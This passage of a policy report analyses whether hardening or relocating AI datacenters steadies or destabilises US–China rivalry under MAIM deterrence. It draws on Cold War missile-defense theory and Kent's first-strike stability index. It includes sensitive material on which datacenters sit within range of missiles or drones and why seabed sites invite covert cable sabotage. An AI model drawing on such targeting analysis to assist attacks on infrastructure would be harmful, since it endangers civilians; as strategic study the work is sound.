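| Colossus 2, Memphis | A large city | An ocean away from China |
| Proposed campus, Utah | Very few | An ocean away from China |
| Huawei Horinger, Inner Mongolia | A large city to the north | Over 500 km inland, but within range of American cruise missiles launched at sea |
| Stargate UAE | Desert near Abu Dhabi | Across the Gulf from Iran |
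| Yandex, Sasovo | A small town | Within range of Ukrainian drones |

Moving a datacenter away from cities can bring it closer to danger. Finnish developers are expanding from Helsinki toward Lapland, and Vogt and Kollars, writing for the Modern War Institute, expect Russia to look for ways to threaten datacenters in northern Europe. They also note that Taiwan is building new datacenters in the south, away from crowded Taipei, which could give China a reason to seize territory there. Distance offers no protection from intercontinental missiles, which can reach any location in the United States or China.

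Some remote regions also contain nuclear missile silos, which are among the most dangerous things to bomb by accident. A company plans a 7.2-gigawatt datacenter campus in Montana, which has 150 of the United States' 450 silos for long-range missiles. In 2021, American researchers found a field of new Chinese silos in Inner Mongolia, a few hundred kilometers from Horinger. If either country detected missiles heading for such a region, it might have only minutes to decide whether their target was a datacenter or its nuclear forces. Keeping datacenters away from military sites, as Delaney advises, therefore seems at least as important as keeping them away from cities.

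Nuclear power stations attract datacenters because they supply steady power, and Amazon has a campus beside one in Pennsylvania. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions forbids attacks on military objectives near a nuclear power station if they might release radiation and cause severe civilian losses. The risk to civilians could therefore deter an attack on a rural datacenter beside a reactor as strongly as on one in a city.

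### Under the sea and in orbit

The most remote datacenters are on the seabed and in space, and all of them are still small. Microsoft ran 864 servers in a sealed cylinder off Scotland's Orkney Islands from 2018 to 2020, but did not turn the experiment into a business. Chinese companies have a commercial site off Hainan and another off Shanghai that uses power from an offshore wind farm. The Shanghai project has a planned capacity of 24 megawatts, about a fiftieth of what Colossus 2's computing hardware can draw.

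Seabed datacenters are close to shore and depend on cables for power and data. A submarine, a team of divers or a ship dragging its anchor could cut those cables. Almost nobody would be hurt, and the owner might struggle to prove that the damage wasn't an accident, as has happened with several cables in the Baltic Sea. This makes seabed datacenters tempting targets for covert sabotage, although their own country's navy and coast guard would usually be nearby.

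Computing in orbit is at an even earlier stage. In 2025 a Chinese group launched 12 satellites designed to process data in space, and the American startup Starcloud launched a satellite carrying a single Nvidia H100. In January 2026 SpaceX asked US regulators for permission to launch up to a million datacenter satellites.

Only the United States, Russia, China and India have destroyed satellites with missiles, though other countries could jam a satellite's signals, hack it or attack its ground stations. A missile strike on an unmanned satellite would kill no one directly, but the debris could harm many bystanders. China's 2007 test left more than 3,000 pieces large enough to track, and after Russia's 2021 test the crew of the International Space Station had to take shelter.

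Debris from an attack on an orbital datacenter would also threaten the attacker's own satellites, so putting datacenters in orbit has a hostage effect too. The effect would be strongest between the United States and China, which both depend heavily on satellites, and weakest against a country like North Korea, which has few to lose. It doesn't protect against jamming or hacking, which create no debris and may be enough to interrupt the datacenter's work.

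## Why did Cold War strategists fear some defenses and welcome others?

MAIM's proponents compare fortified datacenters to missile defenses, which the United States and the Soviet Union limited by treaty in 1972. During the Cold War, most American strategists welcomed measures that protected retaliatory weapons, such as hardened silos, submarines and dispersed bombers. They feared measures that protected cities, above all when the country taking them could also destroy many of its enemy's weapons. Such a country might attack first and rely on its defenses to stop the few weapons that survived.

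Payne (2021), a critic of this view, calls it the stability paradigm and notes that US officials openly endorsed vulnerability to retaliation for much of the Cold War. But the view always had opponents, and even its supporters disagreed about shelters, command bunkers and some kinds of silo.

### Striking back after a surprise attack

In the 1950s Albert Wohlstetter worked at RAND, a research organization that advised the US Air Force. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) argued that a country could deter a surprise attack only with the weapons that would survive it. Strategists call the ability to retaliate after a first attack second-strike capability. Many people at the time assumed that deterrence was automatic once both superpowers had nuclear weapons, which Wohlstetter thought was badly wrong.

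A journalist wrote that ten obsolete bombers armed with hydrogen bombs would deter a country with 10,000 nuclear missiles. Wohlstetter replied that even if the bombers were kept in extremely strong shelters at ten separate sites, each would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving an attack.

Survival was also only one of six hurdles. A retaliatory force had to be affordable and safe in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the order to fire, reach enemy territory, get past air defenses, and destroy its targets despite any shelters. A measure that helped with one hurdle could make another harder. Submarines, for example, were hard to find but also hard to reach with orders. Dispersing bombers was expensive, because a missile costing $16 million could destroy a squadron costing about $500 million over five years. Even allowing for missiles that failed or missed, the attacker had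 a cost advantage of about ten to one. Wohlstetter therefore wanted a combination of measures.

Wohlstetter compared two powerful but vulnerable arsenals to a gun duel in a Western, where each man's only real hope of surviving is to shoot first. If both arsenals can survive an attack, neither side gains much by rushing to attack, and both can wait out a false alarm. He was also wary of putting unprotected missiles close to the Soviet Union. Such missiles could be used in a surprise first strike but would be of little use for retaliation, so the Soviets might take them as a sign that an attack was coming.

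Wohlstetter, the best-known advocate of second-strike forces, also wanted to defend cities, and in 1958 he did not regard protecting people as a threat to peace. He thought that a war could start by accident, and that defenses might then mean 120 million American survivors instead of 50 million.

### When fear of an attack becomes a reason to attack

The economist Thomas Schelling explained how two countries could end up in a war that neither wanted. If both have vulnerable weapons, each has reason to fear a surprise attack and knows that the other's fear might lead it to strike. A country can therefore benefit when its enemy's weapons are safe, because the enemy then has less reason to rush into an attack. The goal is crisis stability, which means that neither side gains by attacking first in a crisis.

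This sometimes reverses the usual advice about disarmament. Schelling, in *The strategy of conflict*, considers a country that needs 100 missiles to survive an attack so that it can retaliate. Suppose each attacking missile has a 50% chance of destroying one of them:

- If the country has 200 missiles, the attacker needs 200 to cut them to 100.
- If it has 400, the attacker has to fire two at each, or 800.
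- If it has 800, the attacker has to fire three at each, or 2,400.

Either side could disarm the other if both had 200 missiles, but not if both had 800. A treaty that cut both arsenals from 800 to 200 would therefore make a surprise attack more attractive.

In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Schelling and Morton Halperin defined arms control to include any military cooperation between enemies that made war less likely or less destructive, or that cut the cost of preparing for it. Under this definition, two rivals could practice arms control by making their missiles harder to destroy.

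In a passage reproduced on the blog Isegoria, Schelling distinguishes two ways to keep retaliatory weapons from being lost in a surprise attack. A country can try to make sure no attack comes as a surprise, or it can make the weapons tough enough to survive one. Relying on warning gives leaders only minutes to decide, and a faulty radar could start a war. Protected weapons give leaders time to find out what has happened. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling argued that a force able to survive an attack would reduce the danger from accidents and false alarms as well as from deliberate attacks.

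### Why McNamara turned against defending cities

In 1964 Glenn Kent, an Air Force general, led a Pentagon study of how to limit the damage from a Soviet nuclear attack. He describes it in his memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense* (RAND, 2008). His team estimated that keeping 70% of Americans alive in a given attack would cost $28 billion, including $12.8 billion for missile defense and $5.2 billion for civil defense.

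The Soviets could respond to a nationwide American defense by building more missiles. For every extra dollar they spent, the United States would have to spend about two to keep 70% of its people alive, or about six to keep 90% alive. Even if 70% survived, about 60 million Americans would die. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, concluded that the United States would probably lose this race and should instead negotiate a limit on nationwide defenses.

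McNamara put the argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in June 1967. The National Security Archive (2021) describes Kosygin as bemused. Earlier that year, Kosygin had told reporters in London that missile defense was meant to save lives and did not cause the arms race.

In a speech that September, McNamara (1967) said that American security rested on "assured destruction", the ability to inflict unacceptable damage on any attacker even after a surprise attack. He said that 400 one-megaton weapons could kill over a third of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry, and that the forces the United States kept on alert carried more than 2,200. In an excerpt in University of Toronto Libraries' *18 September 1967*, he predicted that the Soviets would respond to a heavy American missile defense by adding enough offensive weapons to cancel it out. Both countries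 would then have spent a fortune without becoming safer.

Yet McNamara used the same speech to announce a smaller missile defense, called Sentinel, which he justified mainly as protection against China. Halperin, in *The Decision to Deploy the ABM*, calls the speech the most puzzling event in the affair and looks to bureaucratic and domestic politics for an explanation. The Soviet missile defense around Moscow also put pressure on the administration. In 1969 President Richard Nixon replaced Sentinel with Safeguard, which was meant mainly to defend missile silos. Safeguard fitted the theory better because it protected the American ability to retaliate.

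### What the 1972 treaty allowed

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited missile defense without banning it. It allowed each country two defended areas, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with up to 100 interceptors in each area. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017), the two areas had to be at least 1,300 km apart so that they could not merge into a regional defense. The treaty also banned defenses based at sea, in the air or in space, and required each country to place new early-warning radars along its borders, facing outward.

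A protocol signed in 1974 cut the limit to one area each. The Soviet Union kept its system around Moscow. The United States chose to defend a missile field in North Dakota, but operated that system for only about a year.

One hundred interceptors could not save a country from an enemy with thousands of warheads, but they might save some of its missiles, so the exception for silo fields is consistent with second-strike theory. The exception for capitals is harder to reconcile with that theory, because a defense around Moscow protected millions of people as well as the leaders who would have to order retaliation. The Moscow defense also already existed, which made it difficult to negotiate away.

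The limits on radars mattered as much as the limits on interceptors. Kent later estimated how much a defense with 200 interceptors would weaken an American attack of 1,000 warheads on 1,000 targets. If each interceptor had a 70% chance of success, the defense would stop 140 warheads and save about 14% of the total value of the targets. But some targets were worth much more than others. With radars far enough forward to work out where each warhead was heading, the defenders could concentrate on the 200 most valuable targets and save about 32%, more than twice as much.

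President George W. Bush announced in December 2001 that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and it did so in June 2002. The administration said it was leaving because of the risk of nuclear blackmail by a rogue state, according to the encyclopedia article *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*.

It is hard to say whether this proved McNamara right. The United States and Russia continued to cut their deployed long-range warheads for more than a decade, although a simple action-reaction theory predicts increases. But in 2018 President Vladimir Putin presented several new weapons designed to evade missile defenses and blamed the American withdrawal for them. The American defenses were also too small to show what would happen if one side could stop most of the other's missiles.

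### A way to measure the incentive to strike first

In the 1980s Kent and his colleagues at RAND tried to measure how much a country would gain by attacking before its enemy did. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) defines first-strike stability as a situation in which neither superpower thinks the other has a motive to strike first in a crisis. Kent considered this only one part of crisis stability. Stress, bad information and misread intentions could also start a war, but he did not think anyone could quantify them.

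Kent and David Thaler published their index in 1989. They first calculated the cost of a nuclear war to each side:

- Cost = damage to oneself + 0.3 × (1 − damage to the enemy)

They measured damage as a share of everything a country valued, including its people and industry. The second term counts a failure to hurt the enemy as a cost, but a smaller one than damage at home. The figure of 0.3 was their own choice. They then compared the cost of striking first with the cost of striking second:

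- Index = (US cost if first ÷ US cost if second) × (Soviet cost if first ÷ Soviet cost if second)

An index of 1 means that neither side gains anything by striking first, while an index near 0 means that at least one side would suffer far less if it struck first.

To see how this works, suppose each side has 100 missiles in silos, with three warheads on each. The side that strikes first aims two warheads at every enemy silo, which destroys 90% of the missiles, and fires its other 100 warheads at cities. The victim fires back the 30 warheads on its ten surviving missiles. Suppose each warhead that reaches a city destroys 1% of what the country values. Then:

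- Cost of striking first = 0.30 + 0.3 × (1 − 1.00) = 0.30
- Cost of striking second = 1.00 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.30) = 1.21
- Index = (0.30 ÷ 1.21)² ≈ 0.06

The table shows what happens if each side adds 20 perfect interceptors and both use them to protect missiles, or both use them to protect cities. In the last row, each side has enough interceptors to stop every enemy warhead.

| Interceptors on each side | Damage to the side that strikes first | Damage to the side that strikes second | Cost of striking first | Cost of striking second | Index |
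|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0.30 | 1.21 | 0.06 |
| 20, protecting missiles | 57% | 100% | 0.57 | 1.13 | 0.25 |
| 20, protecting cities | 10% | 80% | 0.16 | 1.07 | 0.02 |
| 300, protecting cities | 0% | 0% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

When the interceptors protect missiles, they can save ten silos by stopping both warheads aimed at each. The victim then has 19 missiles left instead of ten and can retaliate with nearly twice as much damage. When the interceptors protect cities, they stop 20 warheads, whichever side fires them. That is a fifth of the first strike on the cities but two-thirds of the retaliation, so the defense helps the attacker most.

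The example exaggerates how well a first strike would work. Leitenberg (2026) lists obstacles to destroying an enemy's missiles, including unreliable weapons, inaccuracy, and fratricide, in which one warhead's explosion disables another arriving nearby.

### How the result changes as defenses grow

Kent and Thaler found that, for the superpowers' actual forces of the late 1980s, the index was fairly high when neither side had a nationwide defense and also high when both had very strong ones. It fell between those extremes, in what Kent calls a "sinkhole", and was lowest when the United States could stop roughly 4,000 to 6,000 warheads and the Soviet Union 2,000 to 5,000.

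An earlier calculation by Kent and Randall DeValk shows how a country could fall into it. They gave the United States 5,000 missile warheads and the Soviet Union 7,000, and assumed each side could stop 3,800. If the Americans struck first, none of their 1,500 warheads suited to destroying silos would get through. The Soviets could then reply with all 7,000 warheads, and 3,200 would arrive.

If the Soviets struck first with 5,000 such warheads, 1,200 would get through and destroy most of the American silos. The Americans would have 3,800 warheads left, and the Soviet defense could stop all of them. Although both countries have the same defense, only the Soviet Union could escape missile damage, and only by attacking first. Kent and DeValk called this conditional survival.

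Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, concluded that a first strike would generally become more tempting if both countries competed to build nationwide defenses. But they thought both might safely build enough defense to stop an accidental launch or a small attack by a third country.

Their method also produced results that arms controllers disliked. Cutting the number of missile submarines could reduce stability unless a larger share stayed at sea. Sending more submarines to sea and putting more bombers on alert in a crisis could make an attack less likely, because fewer weapons would be exposed. Even secret missiles that violated a treaty could be stabilizing if each side knew the other had some but not where they were. Wohlstetter had been more cautious about alerts because he thought higher readiness, dispersal and mobility would all increase the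 risk of an accident.

The index measures only the advantage of striking first over striking second, which is one of the things that might tempt a government to attack. It is fairly high when only one country has a strong defense, because that country does well and its enemy does badly whoever strikes first. But a country that could attack without being hurt might start a war for reasons other than fear.

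Analysts also sometimes disagreed about missile defense because they were measuring different dangers. Canavan (1997), in *Costs of Strikes Between Vulnerable Missile Forces*, says that some Russian studies looked only at the cost of striking second, and that this often gave very different answers. By that measure, the city defense in the example is an improvement because it cuts the cost of striking second from 1.21 to 1.07.

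### Shelters, bunkers and very hard silos

Strategists who followed the stability paradigm considered civil defense destabilizing because it protects people. Wohlstetter calculated that five half-megaton weapons could kill half the people in an unprotected city of 900,000. With good blast shelters it would take about 60, and with deep rock shelters perhaps more than 1,000. A small retaliatory force that had seemed enough to deter a country might no longer deter it once the country built shelters.

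The effect depends on who has time to use the shelters. Suppose shelters halve the damage from every warhead in the earlier example. If both populations can reach them in time, the index rises from 0.06 to 0.16. If only the attacker's people are in shelters, because their government knew when the war would start, the index falls to 0.01. Plans to evacuate cities are therefore more worrying than shelters that people can reach in minutes. An evacuation during a crisis might also convince the enemy that an attack was coming.

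Whether a defense seems threatening also depends on what else the country has. Switzerland built shelter space for its whole population, but it had no nuclear weapons, so nobody needed to fear that it was preparing a first strike.

Strategists had reasons both to welcome and to fear bunkers for leaders. A government that expects to lose its command posts in the first minutes of a war has reason to fire early, or to let junior officers fire without orders. Hermann writes that experts on the subject generally thought stability would improve if both superpowers were confident that their command systems could survive an attack. But American planners wanted retaliation to threaten the Soviet leadership, and leaders who expected to survive in deep bunkers might fear it less. The stability argument seems stronger, since a leader who survived in a bunker would still have lost most of the country,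 though it justifies protecting the ability to give orders more than it justifies bunkers for thousands of officials.

The most difficult case was a well-protected missile that could be used for counterforce, which means attacking an enemy's weapons and command posts instead of its cities. In 1982 the Reagan administration proposed putting 100 MX missiles, each with ten accurate warheads, in a tight cluster of extremely hard silos. Supporters argued that the Soviets would have no reason to attack missiles they could not destroy. Critics considered the MX a first-strike weapon that the silos would protect. Congress refused to fund the plan, and the Air Force eventually put 50 MX missiles in existing silos.

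Both sides were partly right. Suppose one country in the example makes its silos indestructible and the other does nothing. The index rises from 0.06 to 0.25, almost entirely because the unprotected country no longer gains much by striking first. Its ratio of costs rises from 0.25 to 0.83. The protected country's ratio rises only from 0.25 to 0.30, because its enemy's missiles are as exposed as before. The unprotected country might then decide to launch its missiles at the first sign of an attack, which would increase the danger from false alarms.

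Reducing the number of warheads on each missile avoids much of this problem. A missile with three warheads can threaten more than one enemy missile, which gives the attacker an advantage. In Canavan's model, two forces of 1,000 three-warhead missiles give an index of about 0.6, compared with close to 1 for single-warhead missiles.

### The case for defending people

Donald Brennan, a strategist at the Hudson Institute, thought the United States should put defending lives ahead of defending its retaliatory missiles. In *For the ABM*, Brennan (1969) supported Safeguard but wanted a much larger defense designed to save lives. He wanted the Soviets to build one too, and favored negotiating with them. "We should prefer live Americans to dead Russians", he wrote, as quoted by The Atlas Society. The strategist Fred Iklé made a related moral objection in 1973, comparing deterrence by threats against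 cities to the mass killing of hostages.

Brennan also doubted that mutual vulnerability would work as its supporters claimed. Boylan, Brennan and Kahn (1972), in *An Analysis of "Assured Destruction"*, pointed out that the policy depended on the Soviets sharing it, and that Soviet writings on strategy showed little sign that they did. Soviet leaders might also accept enormous losses in an extreme crisis. If deterrence failed, a country that had planned only to destroy enemy cities would have no way to protect its own and no sensible way to fight.

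They found that Soviet behavior did not fit McNamara's action-reaction theory very well either. The Soviets did not significantly enlarge or improve their bomber force in response to the large American air defenses of the 1950s. Contrary to what the theory would predict, they also criticized Safeguard, which was meant to defend silos, but not the decision to build Sentinel, which was meant to defend cities.

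The American evidence supports McNamara more. In the mid-1960s the Pentagon sped up development of Poseidon, a submarine missile with multiple warheads, partly as a hedge against a full-scale Soviet missile defense. The Soviet attitude also changed. Moscow signed the ABM Treaty in 1972 and strongly opposed President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a program announced in 1983 to develop a nationwide missile shield.

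Kent's work partly supports Brennan's goal. If both countries could stop nearly every missile, neither would gain by striking first, and far fewer people would die if a war happened anyway. But it would be difficult to get there without passing through the sinkhole. Kent and DeValk thought it was possible if both countries kept their remaining weapons well protected along the way. With the forces of the 1980s, however, the United States would have had to build defenses almost twice as fast as the Soviet Union, and it is hard to imagine Moscow agreeing to that. Retaliation would also have had to rely heavily on bombers, because missile defenses could not stop them.

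Kent once explained this analysis to an official of the Strategic Defense Initiative, ending with a chart of the index at different levels of defense. The official said, "This is where we want to be," and pointed near the middle of the chart, where stability was lowest.

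## Does a protected datacenter steady a rivalry or upset it?

Defenders of MAIM think that protecting a datacenter upsets a rivalry, because an owner who fears sabotage less has less reason to hold back. Several researchers at RAND think that protection steadies the rivalry, because it makes rivals less tempted to attack. Both groups borrow from Cold War theory, in which protecting retaliatory weapons is stabilizing and protecting cities is destabilizing. A datacenter isn't clearly either one, so the answer depends a good deal on what it most resembles.

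### What a datacenter corresponds to

| A datacenter resembles | When it | Protecting it would |
|---|---|---|
| A retaliatory weapon | Runs military AI that a state needs in order to hit back | Steady the rivalry, because a first strike achieves less |
| A city | Runs banks, hospitals and other civilian services | Upset the rivalry in theory, because the owner has less to fear from retaliation |
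| A weapons factory | Trains a system that could give its owner a decisive lead | Take away the rival's chance to stop the weapon before it exists |
| A shield | Runs missile defenses or cyber defenses | Upset the rivalry if the shield would let the owner attack safely |

The comparison most favorable to protecting datacenters is with retaliatory weapons, but it doesn't fit very well yet. As far as outsiders know, neither the United States nor China needs an AI datacenter to launch its nuclear missiles, so either could retaliate after losing all its datacenters. This may change if armies come to depend on them. An army that couldn't find targets or coordinate its units without a particular campus would have reason to act before losing it, much as a country with exposed bombers did in the 1950s.

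Datacenters are becoming more comparable to cities. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) write in *Load-Bearing* that AI is rapidly becoming integral to American critical infrastructure, so civilians will suffer more if datacenters go down. Still, a country that protected all its datacenters would lose its cities in a nuclear war, so the protection would hardly free it to start one. In the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon similarly argues that advanced AI may provide new ways to harm a distant population, but that nuclear powers already hold each other's populations hostage.

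MAIM's defenders mostly think of the datacenter as a weapons factory. Hendrycks and Khoja, for example, compare maiming attacks to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. Cold War theory is least helpful here because it dealt mainly with weapons that both superpowers already had, and protecting those preserved a balance. A protected factory may let its owner change the balance, and how much that matters depends on what the factory makes.

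Hendrycks and Khoja include advanced missile defenses among the weapons that a superintelligence could design. Fearon doubts that such defenses would end nuclear deterrence, because a state facing a near-perfect defense could still smuggle in a small bomb or send one toward a port by underwater drone. He also thinks no attacker could be confident of destroying all of a well-prepared enemy's nuclear forces. If he is right, a protected datacenter threatens rivals much less than MAIM's defenders suppose. But Karl Mueller of RAND, in the same collection, argues that leaders' beliefs about what AI can do matter more for stability than its actual capabilities.

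One campus can fill several of these roles in the same week. Its owner can use software to switch chips from answering customers' questions to training a new model, with little visible change outside. Iran has already treated commercial and military technology companies alike. About a month after striking Amazon's datacenters, it named Microsoft, Google and Nvidia as possible targets alongside the defense contractor Boeing, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*. An owner could therefore bury a campus to protect hospitals and banks while a rival saw it as a fortified weapons factory, and the campus could be serving both purposes.

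### The case that protection upsets the balance

Under MAIM, the owner of an AI project holds back because a rival could sabotage it, so protecting the project weakens the deterrent. A threat to retaliate later would be a poor substitute if, as Hendrycks and Khoja fear, a state with superintelligence could completely dominate its rivals. The rivals might then be unable to retaliate.

Hendrycks and Khoja also see exposure as a basis for later agreements. A wary government is unlikely to accept a voluntary halt to AI development unless it can detect and stop violations. If its rival's datacenters are out of reach, it might detect a violation but be unable to do much about it. They see MAIM as temporary and hope it can hold off the most dangerous projects for some years, until states have a more stable arrangement that they can verify.

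A defender of MAIM went further in a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, suggesting that states that value mutual vulnerability might agree to keep their computing centralized even if AI development no longer required it to be so concentrated. Such an agreement would be difficult for companies that are linking distant sites because they can't find enough electricity at one.

The argument is strongest if the first state to finish gains a lasting advantage. If finishing second is only a setback, a rival has much less need for the ability to stop the project, and that ability looks more like a constant danger.

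### The case that protection steadies it

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its whole AI ecosystem more resilient in order to deter conflict. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match or surpass people at a broad range of tasks. Their strategy draws on the developments that stabilized the nuclear rivalry. They also call for ways to counter rivals' new AI-enabled weapons, so that falling behind for a while would be less dangerous. They don't present the strategy as a way to win or slow the AI race.

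According to Mueller's 2025 chapter, a state can intercept attacks, hide or disguise its sites, harden them, or build in enough redundancy that no single loss is crippling. It could keep some of the spare capacity in allied countries. These measures are deterrence by denial, because a rival that expects to fail has less reason to attack. They are also in place before the rival decides, so they don't depend on whether it believes a threat or a promise.

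Mueller adds that most such measures give their owner little offensive power, so they should frighten a rival less than new missiles would. MAIM's defenders could answer that the danger comes from the AI being built in the datacenter, and that a bunker makes that AI more likely to be completed.

Mueller acknowledges that protection has drawbacks. The owner pays most of the cost in advance, and an attacker can target whatever remains unprotected. If an attack is cheap enough, even a tiny chance of success may make it worth trying. A state also can't fully protect its datacenters while leaving them exposed to reassure its rivals. But Mueller thinks the United States would find it hard to leave them exposed deliberately anyway, because its AI industry is large, has many redundant parts and belongs to several private companies.

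Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes a similar strategy that he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also gather better intelligence, keep investing in AI so that it did not fall far behind, and prepare society for AI-related threats. It would hide, disperse and harden parts of its AI infrastructure, defend them against physical and cyber attack, and add backups.

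Mazarr argues that MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backward. Nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to launch a successful first strike, whereas MAIM would have both sides constantly threatening one.

The historical point is sound, but it doesn't fully carry over to datacenters, which are not a means of retaliation so long as missiles and bombers can do that job without them. Protecting a datacenter may discourage an attack by making it likely to fail, but this doesn't amount to a second-strike capability.

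His strategy also has an internal tension, because he wants the United States to watch China's AI progress closely and be more transparent about its own posture while concealing parts of its AI infrastructure. If China copied the concealment, American intelligence agencies would find its progress harder to track. Sarah Kreps, in the RAND collection, argues that the main danger is a long period in which states are unsure how far their rivals have got, and hidden datacenters could prolong it. A state could avoid much of this problem by hardening or dispersing its datacenters openly.

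The main disagreement is over how suddenly AI could change the balance of power. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and to reach some fields well before others, so no single moment would let one country dominate. In that case, a rival that couldn't stop a protected project could still catch up or adapt. Hendrycks and Khoja think automated AI research could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one, and they point out that most frontier AI companies are planning for such research. If they are right, a rival facing a well-protected project would have few good options. Mazarr accepts that leaders who expected a sudden shift might take drastic action even if they were mistaken.

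### Would exposure restrain the owner?

A simple calculation shows how closely the two effects of protection are connected. Suppose a rival expects to lose an amount L if an AI project succeeds. An attack would cost the rival 30, mostly because it might start a wider war. The attack has an 80% chance of stopping an exposed project and a 20% chance of stopping a protected one. The rival gains by attacking if:

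- Exposed project: 0.8 × L > 30, so L > 37.5
- Protected project: 0.2 × L > 30, so L > 150

Whether or not the project is protected, the rival leaves it alone if it expects to lose less than 37.5 and attacks if it expects to lose more than 150. Protection changes the rival's decision only between those values, where it prevents an attack. But in that range the threat to attack an exposed project is believable, so an owner who understood this might never have started the project, and the race might have been avoided.

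Much therefore depends on whether owners would hold back. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubt that they would. They argue, in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, that a state that halts its AI program loses about as much as one whose program a rival destroys, so a state may as well continue and risk an attack.

Suppose that finishing first is worth 100, the project costs 10, and sabotage has an 80% chance of stopping it. Racing is then worth 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10 on average, while not starting is worth 0. Unless sabotage also did other damage, it would have to succeed more than 90% of the time to make racing worse than not starting.

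Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined state. Rivals can threaten only the most dangerous methods, such as an intelligence recursion, so that safer ones look better. In the example, a slower, unthreatened project that costs the same would be the better choice if finishing it were worth more than 20. This is a more modest and more plausible kind of restraint. But the rival would have to know which method the owner was using, and an outsider might struggle to find that out even at an exposed site.

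David Abecassis objects in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) that sabotage can delay an AI project but probably can't defeat it. He notes that Stuxnet, the malicious code that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. In tabletop exercises he has seen, the American and Chinese sides often covertly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both projects but didn't stop them, though he admits the sample is limited. The strike model described earlier in this report also produced delays of about one to five years, even after heavy attacks.

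If the prize is world dominance, a delay may not be enough to deter anyone. Abecassis therefore expects states that rely on MAIM to threaten targets other than AI projects. That would be deterrence by punishment, which he considers more likely to lead to escalation.

Hendrycks and Khoja partly answer this by arguing that rivals would have time to disrupt a recursion, since most projections suggest it would take months or years to produce superintelligence. They add that each act of sabotage would warn the owner that worse could follow. But repeated sabotage works only if the rival can keep getting past the owner's defenses, and the first attack gives the owner a strong reason to improve them.

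Abecassis and Mueller both write about deterrence by denial but apply the term to opposite policies. Abecassis uses it for a state threatening to sabotage a project so that the project fails, while Mueller uses it for the owner protecting the project so that the sabotage fails. This difference stems from a dispute over who the aggressor is. Rehman and colleagues called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", while Hendrycks and Khoja say those words better describe a bid for total dominance, which makes sabotage a form of self-defense.

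Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence work, such as clear red lines and visible attacks. They judge that MAIM lacks four of them and may lack the other three. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this wrongly holds MAIM to the standards of retaliation. Their reply answers the objection about identifying the attacker. The objections about red lines and visibility are harder to dismiss, because a state that acts in advance has to judge how dangerous an unfinished project is, while a state that waits to retaliate only has to notice an attack.

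Wildeford and Delaney also argue that the owner could deter a maiming attack by threatening to retaliate. They cite a 2018 American policy document that left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a vague red line can still deter, citing similar statements by American generals and the fact that nobody has taken down the US power grid with a cyberattack. But if such threats protect the grid, they may protect datacenters too, which would make MAIM's threats less believable.

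A nuclear power could protect a datacenter in an ordinary warehouse by threatening retaliation for any attack on it. The MAIM defender who commented on Wildeford and Delaney's essay calls this "effective hardening" and considers it plausible but destabilizing. A ban on bunkers therefore would not guarantee that datacenters remained vulnerable. Mueller notes that a state could make such threats more believable by putting likely targets near civilians, the opposite of what MAIM's proponents recommend.

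If the critics are right, leaving a datacenter exposed invites attack and does little to restrain its owner, so the argument against protection is much weaker. But not all of them conclude that protection is safe. Wildeford and Delaney describe an American strategy of hardening, secrecy and threats of massive retaliation, and call it risky, though not obviously riskier than a poorly coordinated version of MAIM.

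### Advice that depends on the goal

Delaney has put numbers on these doubts. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it does, he gives a 60% chance that China will attack effectively enough to delay American AI by at least six months. If that happens too, he gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that MAIM will significantly slow AI development.

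He then offers separate advice to people with different goals. Those who prefer mutual sabotage to an American race should want remote datacenters without the very highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals could see what was happening and interfere without using missiles. Those who prefer the race should want hardened datacenters and investment in distributed training, in case AI development has to go underground. They should also want the United States to threaten severe retaliation for an attack, while reassuring China that the United States does not plan to crush it.

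Delaney thinks reasonable people can disagree about the goal because they differ on how bad a nuclear war would be, whether extra time would make AI safe, and how good a future shared with China would be.

Frelinger and Mueller recommend resilience without aiming to win, so hardening is not only for people who want to race, even though this way of sorting the advice suggests it is. But a rival that sees a new bunker can't tell whether its owner is trying to win.

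### When cybersecurity leaves only violent attacks

Datacenter owners can do a lot to prevent cyberattacks and theft, which are among the mildest ways to hold back a rival's AI. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes sites designed to protect AI models from the most capable government hackers. These sites would compartmentalize their systems, use one-way data links, and check mathematically that critical parts work as intended. RAND considers the necessary technology proven and ready to use. However, these sites are for running finished models, and a training site would probably be harder to seal off because researchers there keep changing the code.

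*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends a security standard that would eventually be strong enough to stop sophisticated government attackers. Such a standard would conflict with Delaney's advice to supporters of MAIM, who would want to leave rivals a way in.

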